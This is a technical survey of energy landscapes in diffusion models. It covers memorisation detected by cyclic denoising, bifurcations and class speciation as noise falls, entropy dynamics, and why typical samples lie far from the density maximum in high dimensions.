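Generated images had almost the same divergence as training images from step 5,000 on. An auditor could therefore compare generated images with held-out ones without needing the training set. However, the match began long before any copies appeared, so curvature may be an unreliable sign of copying.

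### Repeated noising and denoising

The basin test in the 2025 paper adds noise to an image once and denoises it once. Pham and colleagues set the noise close to the highest level from which a network near the end of the memorisation phase could still recover the image, then ran the test on networks trained on different numbers of images. Networks trained on few images returned the original, those trained on more returned partial or noisy pictures, and those trained on the most returned different images. Cyclic denoising repeats the noising and denoising many times, starting each time from the previous output, and can find basins without a candidate image to start from.

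#### What an exact model would do

If the score is exact and the sampler adds the correct amount of fresh noise at each step, denoising draws a clean point from the posterior distribution given the noisy one. Noising samples of p_data gives p_σ, and exact denoising turns p_σ back into p_data, so a cycle of noising and denoising leaves the data distribution unchanged. Over many cycles, the process visits every training example in proportion to its frequency.

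It can still stay with one example for a long time. With equally common data at −1 and +1, the chance of switching in one cycle is

½ exp(−1/2σ²) · ⟨sech(z/σ)⟩

where the average is over a standard Gaussian z, and sech is 1/cosh.

| Noise variance per cycle | Chance of switching | Average number of cycles before a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3.4% | 29 |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | about 830 |

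Verma and colleagues prove more generally that a run starting at a training example returns to it in the next cycle with a probability of at least 1 − ½ Σ exp(−D²/8σ²), where the sum is over the distances D to all other training examples. For the two-point data at variance 0.25, this lower bound is 93%, and the actual probability is 96.6%. The theorem also covers runs that start within a quarter of the distance from a training example to its nearest neighbour in the training set. It does not cover how a run reaches this neighbourhood from far away.

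#### What Stable Diffusion does

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* applied 10,000 denoising cycles to Stable Diffusion v1.4 without a prompt. The amplitude of a cycle is the fraction of the denoising schedule it covers. The idea comes from experiments on disordered solids, which settle into a stable arrangement when shaken gently and repeatedly but keep rearranging when shaken strongly.

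Similarly, the model's successive outputs stopped resembling each other closely above a critical amplitude, which was the same whether the runs started from photographs, generated images or pure noise. The attractors also changed with amplitude. Weak cycles led to the plain images and moving stripes already described, moderate ones to company logos and web placeholders, and strong ones to product photographs and furnished rooms. At an amplitude of 0.86, one run kept producing a picture of a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles before moving to another room.

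A reverse image search found near-copies of these rooms on shopping sites, where sellers paste different artworks onto the same background. Earlier researchers had traced both rooms to duplicated training images. In a CIFAR-10 model, a run moved between a car known to be memorised and its mirror image, probably because training used flipped copies.

The exact calculation explains the long stays but not why they occur at these particular images. With an exact model, the cycles would visit every training image in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. A preference for a few images must come from duplicates in the data, network errors that accumulate over the cycles, or both. The plain-colour images can only come from errors, unless the training data contain them.

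A further test first used a prompt to bring each run to an image and then removed the prompt for 1,000 cycles. Of five runs for each prompt, the number that kept the image was:

| Prompt | Runs that kept the image |
|---|---|
| Ann Graham Lotz (known memorised image) | 4 |
| Prince and Warner Brothers (known) | 4 |
| Aretha Franklin lawsuit (known) | 1 |
| Netflix subscribers (known) | 0 |
| Freddy Adu signing (known) | 0 |
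| Abbey Road album cover (guessed) | 0 |

The guessed prompt had produced a rough version of the famous scene, and that image disappeared fastest. Staying put is therefore evidence that an image was memorised, but an image that leaves may also be memorised, since two known memorised images left in every run.

#### Attractors that match no training image

Verma and colleagues used the same procedure at different stages of training. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, about 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies after 20,000 training steps. After 500 cycles that added noise of about σ = 0.34, more than 30% were copies. Cycles with noise of about σ = 2 produced no such rise. At an earlier checkpoint, ordinary sampling produced no copies, but cycling still produced some.

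They call this latent memorisation. Cycling does show that some training images have basins that the sampler seldom reaches. But the 30% is not the share of copies in the model's distribution. In an exact model, cycling could not change the share of copies, so the rise also shows that the network's denoising does not properly undo the added noise.

Their other finding weakens the use of long stays as evidence of copying. In a CIFAR-10 model trained on 8,192 images, many runs settled on images that matched no single training example:

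| Training step | Share of runs in such attractors |
|---|---|
| 49,500 | 50.9% |
| 83,000 | 16.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.98% |

The early ones were stripes, mixed colours or nearly uniform images, while some at 83,000 steps contained recognisable objects. Like Pham and colleagues' spurious states, they have a basin but no training image. However, they were most common before the network began to memorise, and Verma and colleagues found them by cycling at low amplitude rather than by looking for repeated outputs. Verma and colleagues consider it an open question how these basins form and why they disappear.

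Cycling also improved the detection of memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion, but it required more computation. Verma and colleagues compared the score divergence with and without the prompt for 500 memorised and 2,000 ordinary prompts. Sixty cycles raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.944. Wen and colleagues' detector, which needs no cycling, reached 0.990 on the same prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, cycling found 86.6% of the memorised prompts and the simpler detector found 83.8%. Cycling had a larger advantage, 82.0% to 74.0%, when the ordinary prompts came from the model's own training collection, but the simpler detector did better when they came from other sources.

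## How one energy minimum splits into several as the noise falls

During generation the landscape goes from a single bowl to many valleys, and the curvature at each point determines where and when it splits.

### Curvature and the covariance of the clean data

The score is β(⟨y⟩ − x), where β = 1/σ² and ⟨y⟩ is the average clean point given x. To differentiate it, we need to know how ⟨y⟩ changes when x moves. The log-probability of a clean point y given x is log p_data(y) − ½β‖x − y‖² − log Z_σ(x), and its gradient with respect to x is

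β(y − x) − β(⟨y⟩ − x) = β(y − ⟨y⟩)

Moving x toward y therefore raises the probability of clean points on that side of the average. Multiplying by y and averaging gives the derivative of ⟨y⟩, which is βC(x), where C(x) is the covariance of the clean point given x. Hence

∇² log p_σ(x) = −βI + β²C(x)

So the energy curves downward, as on a ridge, only in directions where the clean point's variance exceeds σ².

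Suppose the data have mean zero and every data point is the same distance from the origin. Observing x = 0 then leaves the probabilities of the data points unchanged, so the denoiser returns the data mean, 0, and C(0) is the covariance of the data. The origin is therefore a minimum of the energy while σ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of this covariance, and stops being one when σ² falls below it. For the data −1 and +1 the variance is 1, so the threshold is σ² = 1, as found earlier from the energy.

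The landscape can split more than once when the data covariance has several large eigenvalues. For example, four equally common points at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a covariance with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The two coordinates are independent, so the energy is the sum of a function of each. It has one minimum when σ² is above 9, two when σ² is between 9 and 1, and four when σ² is below 1. As σ² falls from 9 towards 1, the two minima move close to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each halfway between two data points, so the horizontal position settles long before the vertical one.

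### Most splits are lopsided

Without the symmetry, the centre is not even a stationary point. If +1 makes up a fraction w of the data and −1 the rest, the minima solve x = tanh(x/σ² + ½ log(w/(1 − w))), and a second one appears at these noise levels:

| Weights of +1 and −1 | Variance of the data | σ² at which a second minimum appears | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
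| 51:49 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.30 |
| 80:20 | 0.64 | 0.45 | −0.74 |
| 99:1 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.87 |

In the 80:20 case, the original valley slides smoothly from the data mean toward +1 without splitting, and at σ² = 0.45 a new valley and a new ridge appear together some distance away. The largest eigenvalue overestimates the threshold for 80:20 and underestimates it for 99:1. Even a 51:49 imbalance moves the threshold by 9%, because the shift grows as the two-thirds power of the imbalance.

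Mathematicians call the symmetric split a pitchfork bifurcation and the lopsided one a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The corner modes of the triangle also disappeared through a fold. In *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, Causin and Marta (2026) prove that the fold is the generic case and that a pitchfork needs an exact reflection symmetry in the data. When they tested this on pairs of Fashion-MNIST clothing classes, using the exact score of the images, the classes separated through a fold. A pitchfork appeared only after they made the data artificially symmetric.

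They also found that, to first order, a small error in the score affects the threshold only through its component along the direction in which the new valley opens. Their tests with trained networks were consistent with this, and some small networks never separated the two classes even though their overall error was small.

### Symmetry breaking and late starts

Most of the literature nevertheless started from the pitchfork. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) borrowed the idea of symmetry breaking from physics. Hot iron has no preferred magnetic direction, but it settles on one as it cools, although the laws governing its atoms favour none. Similarly, when the data are −1 and +1, the landscape is symmetric about zero at every noise level, but each generated sample ends on one side, so the samples are symmetric only as a collection.

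In this account, the random kicks near the split determine which valley the point ends up in. Earlier kicks have little effect because the single valley pulls the point back to its centre, and later kicks have little effect because the point returns to the valley it is already in.

If the early stage does so little, a sampler should be able to skip it. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA images that normally generate in 1,000 steps. They started the sampler at later and later steps, always from standard Gaussian noise. FID at first stayed about the same or sometimes improved, then got sharply worse once the start was late enough.

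They then gave fast samplers a late start from a Gaussian suited to the noisy data at that step. With DDIM, FID changed as follows (lower is better):

| Number of steps | CIFAR-10, ordinary start | CIFAR-10, late start | CelebA 32×32, ordinary start | CelebA 32×32, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.79 | 15.98 | 11.37 | 7.27 |
| 5 | 44.61 | 26.36 | 23.45 | 10.83 |
| 3 | 109.37 | 42.31 | 45.34 | 16.24 |

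The large gains show that the noisy data are close to a Gaussian during the early steps. They are weaker evidence for a split, because if the data were exactly Gaussian, the sampler could start at any noise level without loss, yet the landscape would never split. Some of the gain may also come from spending the few available steps on a shorter range of noise levels.

### The sampler's potential is a different landscape

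For the data −1 and +1, Raya and Ambrogioni put the split at σ² = √2 rather than 1. Both values are correct, but they belong to different curves. Raya and Ambrogioni studied the potential whose downhill slope is the sampler's average motion. In the additive convention this potential has the same minima as −log p_σ, because the sampler moves along the score. The variance-preserving convention also shrinks the data toward 0 as it adds noise, so the sampler has to push points back outward. In those coordinates the potential of the random sampler is

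−log p(x) − ¼‖x‖²

up to a factor that depends only on the noise schedule. The deterministic sampler uses half the score and the same outward push, so its potential is −½ log p(x) − ¼‖x‖².

When the additive noise variance is σ² = 1.25, the variance-preserving convention multiplies the data by α = 2/3. For the random sampler, setting the slope to zero gives x = (12/13) tanh(1.2x), which has solutions at 0 and ±0.48.

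| Curve for the data −1 and +1 | Minima at σ² = 1.25 | σ² at which the centre stops being a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| −log p, additive coordinates | 0 | 1 |
| −log p, variance-preserving coordinates | 0 | 1 |
| Random sampler's potential, variance-preserving | ±0.48 | 1.41 |
| Deterministic sampler's potential, variance-preserving | ±1.40 | never a minimum |

Causin and Marta call the change in the density "density speciation" and describe the change in the sampler's motion as the end of "drift confinement". They prove that rescaling the coordinates does not change the density's threshold, but that the sampler's threshold depends on the type of sampler and the noise process. If the forward process ends at noise of variance 2 instead of 1, the threshold moves to 1.24 for the random sampler and to 2 for the deterministic one.

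A split in the sampler's potential is not evidence that the data have clusters. For Gaussian data with variance 4, −log p_σ has one minimum at every noise level, but the random sampler's potential loses its minimum at σ² = 2 because the sampler has to widen a Gaussian of variance 1 into one of variance 4. The function to plot when looking for valleys in the data is therefore −log p_σ. The sampler's potential is useful for finding when nearby trajectories start to move apart.

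### Speciation

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, studied when a sample's class, such as panda or seashore, becomes fixed. They call this speciation, by analogy with evolution. It happens after an early stage of almost pure noise and before the sample collapses onto a training example, as it would if the score were exact.

Their forward process shrinks the data by e^(−t) at time t, so the equivalent additive noise variance is e^(2t) − 1. If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, their criterion is

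Λe^(−2t) = 1, or σ² = Λ − 1

The reasoning is that the noise hides the classes once it is as large as the spread of the data along the main direction. Taken literally, this gives σ² = Λ, which is the equal-length criterion again. Biroli and colleagues treat the exact constant as a convention, since the two versions agree when Λ is large.

The criterion assumes that the main direction separates two classes. For two Gaussian classes of variance 1, centred on −3 and +3, Λ is 10 and the criterion predicts a split at σ² = 9, but the landscape splits at σ² = 8. A single Gaussian with variance 10 has the same Λ, but its landscape never splits.

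To test the criterion, Biroli and colleagues ran the sampler down to time t, made two copies of the current point, and continued both with independent noise. They measured how often the copies ended in the same class. This probability is ½ if the point has not committed to a class and 1 if it has. In simulations of two-Gaussian mixtures, the probability curves for different dimensions crossed at about 0.775.

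That number can be calculated from the landscape. In the two-value example, two copies of the same noisy point end in the same class with probability ½(1 + ⟨tanh²(x/σ²)⟩), averaged over noisy points x. At σ² = 1, where the minimum splits, this is 0.775, so the copies still end in different classes 22% of the time. Biroli and colleagues' mixtures split exactly at their predicted time, which is why the curves cross there in every dimension.

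They repeated the experiment with trained networks, each on images from two classes, and used a separate classifier to label the results.

| Data | Λ | Predicted time ½ log Λ | Equivalent σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16×16 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 2.05 | 7.7 |

Dividing time by the predicted value made the five curves look much alike, which is good support for a formula that uses only the covariance of the data.

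Samples can commit to a class without the landscape splitting. Guth and colleagues' mixture of two Gaussians with a common centre has one mode at every noise level, but its samples separate into two spheres as the noise falls. Achilli and colleagues (2026) developed a definition of speciation that covers such cases, which *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises. Under this definition, two classes merge when the average evidence that a noisy point gives for its own class is no larger than the random variation in that evidence. The definition also covers classes that differ only in their correlations, and it gives a sequence of speciation times when classes contain subclasses.

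### Entropy and information

Recent work measures commitment through uncertainty about the clean data. The entropy H(y | x) is the average uncertainty that remains about the clean point after observing the noisy one. Stančević and Ambrogioni (2025), in *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion*, relate its rate of change to the length of the score. In additive coordinates the relation is

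dH/dσ² = ½(d/σ² − ⟨‖score‖²⟩)

The average squared length of the score equals minus its average divergence, so the curvature formula turns the right-hand side into ⟨trace C(x)⟩/2σ⁴. The curvature of the landscape and the flow of information both depend on the covariance of the clean point. When the clean point is uncertain, the average score is short and steers the sampler only weakly, so the outcome depends mostly on the random noise.

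For the data −1 and +1:

| σ² | Probability that two copies agree | Rise in entropy per unit of σ² | Rise in entropy per unit of log σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The entropy changes fastest at a noise level somewhat below the split, and the exact level depends on whether one measures progress in σ² or in its logarithm. A peak in the entropy's rate of change therefore indicates a range of noise levels rather than a single one.

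Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, apply the same idea to class labels. Each pair of classes contributes to the rate in proportion to how easy the two are to confuse and how much their scores differ. At high noise the scores are almost equal, and at low noise the classes are easy to tell apart, so the contribution peaks in between. They estimated these peaks in a small ImageNet model and in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Restricting the labels to one distinction at a time gave a separate curve for each, so the method can show when a particular distinction becomes fixed in the picture. The method also works for the general classes of Achilli and colleagues, which can separate without creating a new valley.

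Averages hide differences between individual samples. Stančević and Ambrogioni found that the entropy along a single path can rise temporarily during generation, and that its variance across paths peaks around the speciation time. Their analysis assumes the exact score.

### The layer between two modes

Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, describes the ridge between two valleys with the Burgers equation, a simple model of how waves in a fluid steepen into shocks. Blurring a density is the same as letting heat spread through it, so p_σ obeys the heat equation with σ²/2 as time. In one dimension it follows that the score s obeys

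∂s/∂τ = ∂²s/∂x² + 2s ∂s/∂x, with τ = σ²/2

and that −2s solves the Burgers equation exactly. Generation runs this equation backwards, which sharpens the boundaries between modes.

For two Gaussian modes at −a and +a, let v be the variance of each mode after adding noise. The score is

s(x) = −x/v + (a/v) tanh(ax/v)

The tanh term has the shape of a Burgers shock. It switches from pulling left to pulling right within a layer of width v/a. The slope of the score at the midpoint between the modes is (a² − v)/v², which changes sign at v = a², where the single energy minimum splits into two. The switch becomes a true jump only if the modes are single points and the noise goes to zero.

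Sarkar extends this to any boundary between two parts of a density. The boundary adds κ²/4 to the curvature of the log-density, where κ is the slope of the log-ratio of the two parts. The covariance formula gives the same term. On the boundary, the clean point is equally likely to belong to either part, so its variance includes a quarter of the squared distance between the two parts' average clean points. Dividing that distance by σ² gives κ.

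The most useful result concerns errors. Two trajectories of the deterministic sampler that start close together near the ridge move apart as the noise falls. In one dimension trajectories cannot cross, so the share of samples between two neighbours stays constant, and their spacing grows as the density between them falls. From the split down to variance v, the spacing at the midpoint therefore grows by the ratio of the densities there:

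exp(½[a²/v − 1 − log(a²/v)])

With a = 3 and modes of variance 1, the midpoint density falls by a factor of 18.2, from 0.0807 at the split to 0.0044 without noise. Sarkar gives the same factor.

Sarkar links this to the known sensitivity of diffusion models to errors at low noise, but by the formula, errors made near the split grow the most. An error made at σ² = 8, where the valley splits, grows 18-fold, compared with 6.7-fold at σ² = 1 and 1.4-fold at σ² = 0.1. The full factor applies only to the roughly 0.3% of samples that end within the layer. The others leave it earlier and fall into a valley.

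### How far the phrase "phase transition" applies

For an exact density, the number of energy minima changes at a definite noise level, even in one dimension with two data points. This differs from a phase transition as physicists usually define it, in which the free energy stops being smooth, because that happens only in an infinitely large system. The energy E_σ(x) is smooth in both x and σ at every positive noise level, including the one where the number of minima changes.

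#### Mean-field exponents

Critical exponents describe how quantities change near a transition. In the thermodynamics paper, Ambrogioni derives them from the equation m = tanh(m/σ²) and places diffusion models in the mean-field class, along with the Curie–Weiss magnet. Just below σ² = 1, the minima are at about ±√(3(1 − σ²)), so their distance from the centre grows as the square root of 1 − σ², an exponent of ½. When σ² is above 1, adding a constant h to the input at each round of denoising moves the resting point from 0 to about h/(σ² − 1), which grows without limit as σ² approaches 1. At σ² = 1, the displacement is proportional to the cube root of h.

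These values follow from the first few terms of a Taylor expansion, so any smooth symmetric curve whose minimum splits in two has the same exponents. We can learn little about images in particular from them. A fold has different laws. For example, its barrier grows with exponent 3/2 instead of 2.

The unlimited response also requires repeated denoising at fixed σ, with enough time to settle. A single pass of the denoiser multiplies a small change in x by C(0)/σ², which is exactly 1 at the split. A sampler passes through the threshold in limited time, so it amplifies differences by a finite amount, like the factor of 18 above.

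#### The limit of many dimensions

In Biroli and colleagues' theory, trajectories commit to a class abruptly in high dimensions. The distance between the classes in their mixtures grows as the square root of the dimension d, so speciation happens at about t = ½ log d. As d grows, the probability that two copies agree becomes a step function of t divided by this speciation time. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same three regimes in models that add noise to discrete symbols, and identifies speciation there as a second-order transition, in which order grows continuously from zero.

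The sharpness of the split depends on how one measures time. For two point-like classes, the agreement probability depends only on σ²/Λ, and in any dimension it rises from 60% to 97% as σ² falls from 4Λ to Λ/4. In Biroli and colleagues' time variable, this rise takes about 1.4 units, while the speciation time grows as ½ log Λ. For CIFAR-10, the speciation time is 1.41, so the rise takes about as long as the speciation time. Narrowing the rise to a tenth of the speciation time would require a Λ of about 10¹².

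Handke and colleagues found the same dependence in the entropy. The transition sharpens with dimension when they divide variance-preserving time by the speciation time. When they use the noise level instead, the transition window and the speciation scale both grow as √d, so the transition never becomes sharp relative to that scale. They consider it unclear what this difference means in practice.

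#### Trained networks

In *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, Ambrogioni (2026) looks for mode softening, another sign of criticality, in networks. Mode softening is the loss of resistance to slow, large-scale variations that physical systems show near a transition. With an exact score, the centre first becomes unstable along the main directions of the data covariance. A convolutional network treats every location in an image alike, so its instabilities should be waves across the image, and the longest waves should become unstable first.

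Ambrogioni measured how strongly the sampler's motion opposes waves of different lengths. In a network trained on black-and-white Fashion-MNIST images and in EDM2, a large ImageNet model, the opposition to long waves weakened around the noise level at which visible patterns began to form. With an exact score for just two patterns, it did not weaken.

In a simplified model built from small image patches, the theory also predicts that a slower passage through the threshold gives larger first patches, with their size scaling as the speed of passage to the power −¼. Simulations gave an exponent of −0.245 (95% interval −0.344 to −0.170), but they used far weaker noise and a far slower passage than real sampling. Ambrogioni says it is not established that the result holds for ordinary generation.

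Ambrogioni applied classifier-free guidance to EDM2 only briefly, at either the estimated critical noise level or a random one. Guidance at the critical level made images match their class better for almost all of the ten classes tested. The random levels are a fairly easy baseline, though, because they were drawn uniformly in σ and many fell at high noise, where there is little structure to guide. Comparing against several levels just above and below the critical one would be a better test. Ambrogioni calls these effects out-of-equilibrium instabilities that produce finite crossovers, and distinguishes them from equilibrium phase transitions.

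Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026), in *Meltdown*, found a practical failure that resembles a trajectory crossing a ridge. They studied two networks that reconstruct a 3D surface from a sparse set of points. Moving the points slightly along the surface could break the output into hundreds of pieces, and a targeted search found such movements for 90–100% of the shapes tested. With 400 points on a sphere, the output stayed in one piece as they gradually moved the points, then broke into about a hundred pieces within a very narrow range of movement.

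They traced the failure to one internal signal at the first denoising step. Modifying that signal prevented the failure in 98.3% of cases for one network and 84.6% for the other on a set of scanned household objects. Groups of trajectories separated soon after that step, as they would near a split in the landscape. Early differences can therefore decide the outcome in a trained network, but the experiment does not establish that a new energy minimum appeared at that moment, because a small change in the input can also push a trajectory across an existing ridge.

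## Why the lowest energy is not where typical samples lie

A model's usual outputs have higher energy than the minimum, which is where the density is highest. The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in thousands of dimensions differences in volume can outweigh enormous differences in density. The density also depends on which numbers represent an image, so changing the representation can move the lowest-energy points without changing how often any image occurs.

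### Density and volume

The energy −log p of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is lowest at the origin, and at distance r it is ½r² above that minimum. For a sample, r² is the sum of the squares of 3,072 standard normal numbers. Each square averages 1, so a typical sample lies at r ≈ √3072 ≈ 55.4, with an energy about 1,536 above the minimum. More than 95% of samples have a radius between 54 and 57.

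The density at the origin is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density at a typical sample, but there is almost no room near the origin. The volume of a thin shell grows as r³⁰⁷¹, so the probability of a radius r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹ exp(−½r²). Minus the log of this is

½r² − 3071 log r

up to a constant, which has its minimum at √3071 ≈ 55.4. This is a free energy for the radius. The first term is the energy and the second measures how many points share that radius, much as the group of ten states outweighed the single ground state by its number.

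| Dimensions | Root-mean-square distance from the mode | Average energy above the minimum | Chance of landing within distance 1 of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.017% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 1,536 | about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹² |

Even a ball of radius 50, which reaches nine tenths of the way to the typical radius, contains only about 3 samples in 10¹⁵.

Langevin dynamics reaches the same balance. With a small step size η, each gradient step lowers r² by about 2ηr², and the added noise raises it by 2η per dimension on average. These changes cancel when r² equals the number of dimensions.

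The smoothed density around an isolated training image also has this shape, scaled by σ. Noisy versions of the image lie about σ√d away from it, where −log p_σ is about d/2 higher than at the minimum. The attractors of repeated denoising are local minima of −log p_σ, so they don't look like typical noisy inputs.

A sample's energy is also a poor guide to whether it can cross from one valley to another. Suppose two equally common images in 3,072 dimensions are 10 apart and σ = 0.5. In −log p_σ, the pass between their valleys is 49 above the floor, while a typical noisy sample is 1,536 above it. The sample is still very unlikely to cross, because its extra energy is spread over all 3,072 directions, about ½ in each, and only one direction leads over the pass. The noise would have to reach ten standard deviations in that direction, which happens about once in 10²³ draws.

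The volume term also dominates when the data fall into classes. Guth and colleagues consider two classes, each spread evenly over its own region. If class i has frequency f_i and its region has a typical width r_i in each of d dimensions, then inside that region, up to a constant that depends on the region's shape,

−log p = d log r_i − log f_i

With d = 4,096, making a class 1% wider in every direction raises its energy by 41. Making it 99 times as rare raises the energy by only 4.6. A class with 1% of the images can therefore have an energy 36 units lower than the class with the other 99%, because its images vary slightly less.

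### The densest images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler to see what a diffusion model's density looks like at its highest points. It runs an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then continues with the random sampler's steps without adding fresh noise. The result approximates the most probable clean image given the noisy one, and for Gaussian data it is exact up to a small error from the lowest noise level. An exact method for other data exists, but each step on 256 by 256 pixel images would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score once.

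For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a sampler ends closer to the mode the earlier it stops adding fresh noise. An ordinary sampler that starts at σ = 80 finishes near radius 55.4. If the fresh noise stops at σ = 1, the sample ends at radius 39.2, and if the sampler never adds any, it ends at 0.69.

On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared each high-density image with 512 ordinary samples drawn from the same noisy starting point. At every noise level they tried, the high-density image was more probable given that starting point than any of the ordinary samples. The high-density images also had much higher overall density. The table gives the average −log p in bits per dimension, where lower means denser, for the densest setting they report for each model.

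| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (trained for image quality) | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For the faces, the difference of 5 bits per dimension, over 196,608 dimensions, makes the high-density images about 10²⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as dense as ordinary ones. The negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1, unlike the probability of a single image with whole-number pixel values.

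These images are not good pictures. They were blank when the fresh noise stopped at a high noise level, resembled cartoon drawings when it stopped at a moderate level, and were blurry when it stopped at a low level. The training sets contained no cartoons. In practice, the ordinary sampler never produced such images, just as a Gaussian sampler never produces the origin.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred 192 test photographs of faces by six amounts. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 sharp and blurred pictures, the log-density had a 97% correlation with the picture's file size as a PNG, a lossless format. Much of this correlation must come from the blurring, which varies detail far more than ordinary photographs do.

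*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) later tested generated images without added blur. For EDM2, the large ImageNet model, −log p_σ had a correlation of up to 84% with PNG size, compared with 29% for a recent estimate of the number of directions in which an image can vary. The correlation was strongest at an intermediate noise level, equivalent to additive noise of about σ = 0.61 in the model's own units, rather than at the lowest. The density also varied with the subject, and foxes and whistles, for instance, had clearly different distributions.

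#### Why less detail means higher density

*Understanding Likelihood in Diffusion Models*, a companion blog post to both papers, offers several explanations without choosing one. One is that training only constrains the network near real images, so it can assign a high density to blank ones. Another is a counting argument. There are far more ways to photograph a tree, with all its leaves, than an apple on a plain background. If both subjects are equally common, each particular tree picture must have a lower density.

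The counting argument explains more than the network's lack of constraint far from its training data does. That lack of constraint might account for the extreme densities of blank images, but not for the relation between density and detail among ordinary samples, where the network has had plenty of training. The ImageNet measurements below also show this relation in real photographs.

Density can also serve as a control for detail. Shrinking the starting noise before running the deterministic sampler gives a smoother picture with the same content. Karczewski and colleagues prove that this raises the final log-density if a condition on the scores holds, and it held for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and all of those tested in EDM2. A more precise method multiplies the score by

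1 + √(2d) Φ⁻¹(q)/‖σ · score‖²

where q is the desired percentile of log-density and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard deviations. In 3,072 dimensions, ‖σ · score‖² is close to 3,072 at high noise, so aiming for the 99th percentile multiplies the score by only about 1.06. Typical samples occupy such a narrow range of densities at that stage that a 6% change is enough to move a sample to its edge. Much larger changes push the point out of the region where the network has learned to denoise.

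### The range of densities among real photographs

In a Gaussian, all samples have nearly the same density. If this were also true of photographs, their energies would be almost equal. Guth and colleagues tested this with their energy network on greyscale versions of all 50,000 ImageNet test images at 64 by 64 pixels, so d = 4,096. They measured log-density in decibels per dimension, where a difference of 10 means the densities differ by a factor of 10⁴⁰⁹⁶.

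The images' log-densities spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, so the densest image had about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the density of the least dense. The log-densities of 50,000 samples from a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions would span about 0.4 decibels per dimension. Two networks trained on separate data differed by only about 0.1, so the choice of training images does not explain the wide range.

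The images with the highest density show small objects on a blank, often white, background, and those with the lowest density are filled with fine texture. Changing the brightness hardly affected the density, while raising the contrast lowered it. Guth and colleagues also found that images that need few wavelet coefficients, which record local changes at several scales, tended to have higher density, though the relation was loose.

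Fading any photograph to a uniform grey therefore raises its density throughout the fade. Fading out one photograph and then fading in another gives a path between them with no energy barrier. In this landscape, ordinary photographs lie on the slopes of a valley with a blank image near the bottom. The contrast measurements support this description better near the photographs than near blank images, where training examples are scarce.

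#### Volumes that compensate

The least dense images appear in the test set, even though others are 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as dense, because low-density regions have far more volume. The share of images at a given density equals that density times the volume of the region that has it. Any density band that contains at least one of the 50,000 test images probably holds at least around a hundred-thousandth of the probability. So as density falls by some 14,000 powers of ten, volume must grow by the same factor, to within about five powers of ten.

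The average log-density also gives an estimate of the number of natural images. It corresponds to 4.20 bits per pixel, or about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ images, out of roughly 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible greyscale images of that size.

#### A Gumbel distribution

The log-densities followed a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that usually describes the largest of many random numbers. It had a long tail of images with very high density and a short tail of low-density ones. The fitted peak was at 9.57 decibels per dimension, with a scale parameter of 3.17. If an image model had many independent parts, its log-density would be a sum of many independent terms and would follow a narrow Gaussian instead.

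Guth and colleagues regard this as unexplained, but they give a simple distribution with the same shape. Each sample lies in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, at a distance r drawn from an exponential distribution. The density at that point is proportional to e^(−r)/r⁴⁰⁹⁵, so log p is almost exactly −4095 log r plus a constant. Minus the log of an exponential random number has a Gumbel distribution, so log p is very nearly Gumbel too. The scale would be 4.34 rather than 3.17, so matching ImageNet requires distances that vary somewhat less than exponential ones. By analogy, one broad quantity, like the overall contrast of an image, could produce much of the range in density, since doubling r lowers the log-density by 3 decibels per dimension.

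### Local dimension

The link between density and detail becomes clearer if we count the directions in which an image can vary. Guth and colleagues add noise of level σ to a clean image y many times and denoise each version. The effective dimension is the average squared error divided by σ²:

d_eff(y, σ) = ⟨‖y − denoiser(x)‖²⟩/σ²

If the data near y fill a flat n-dimensional surface, the denoiser removes the noise perpendicular to the surface but can't remove the noise along it. The remaining expected squared error is nσ², so d_eff = n.

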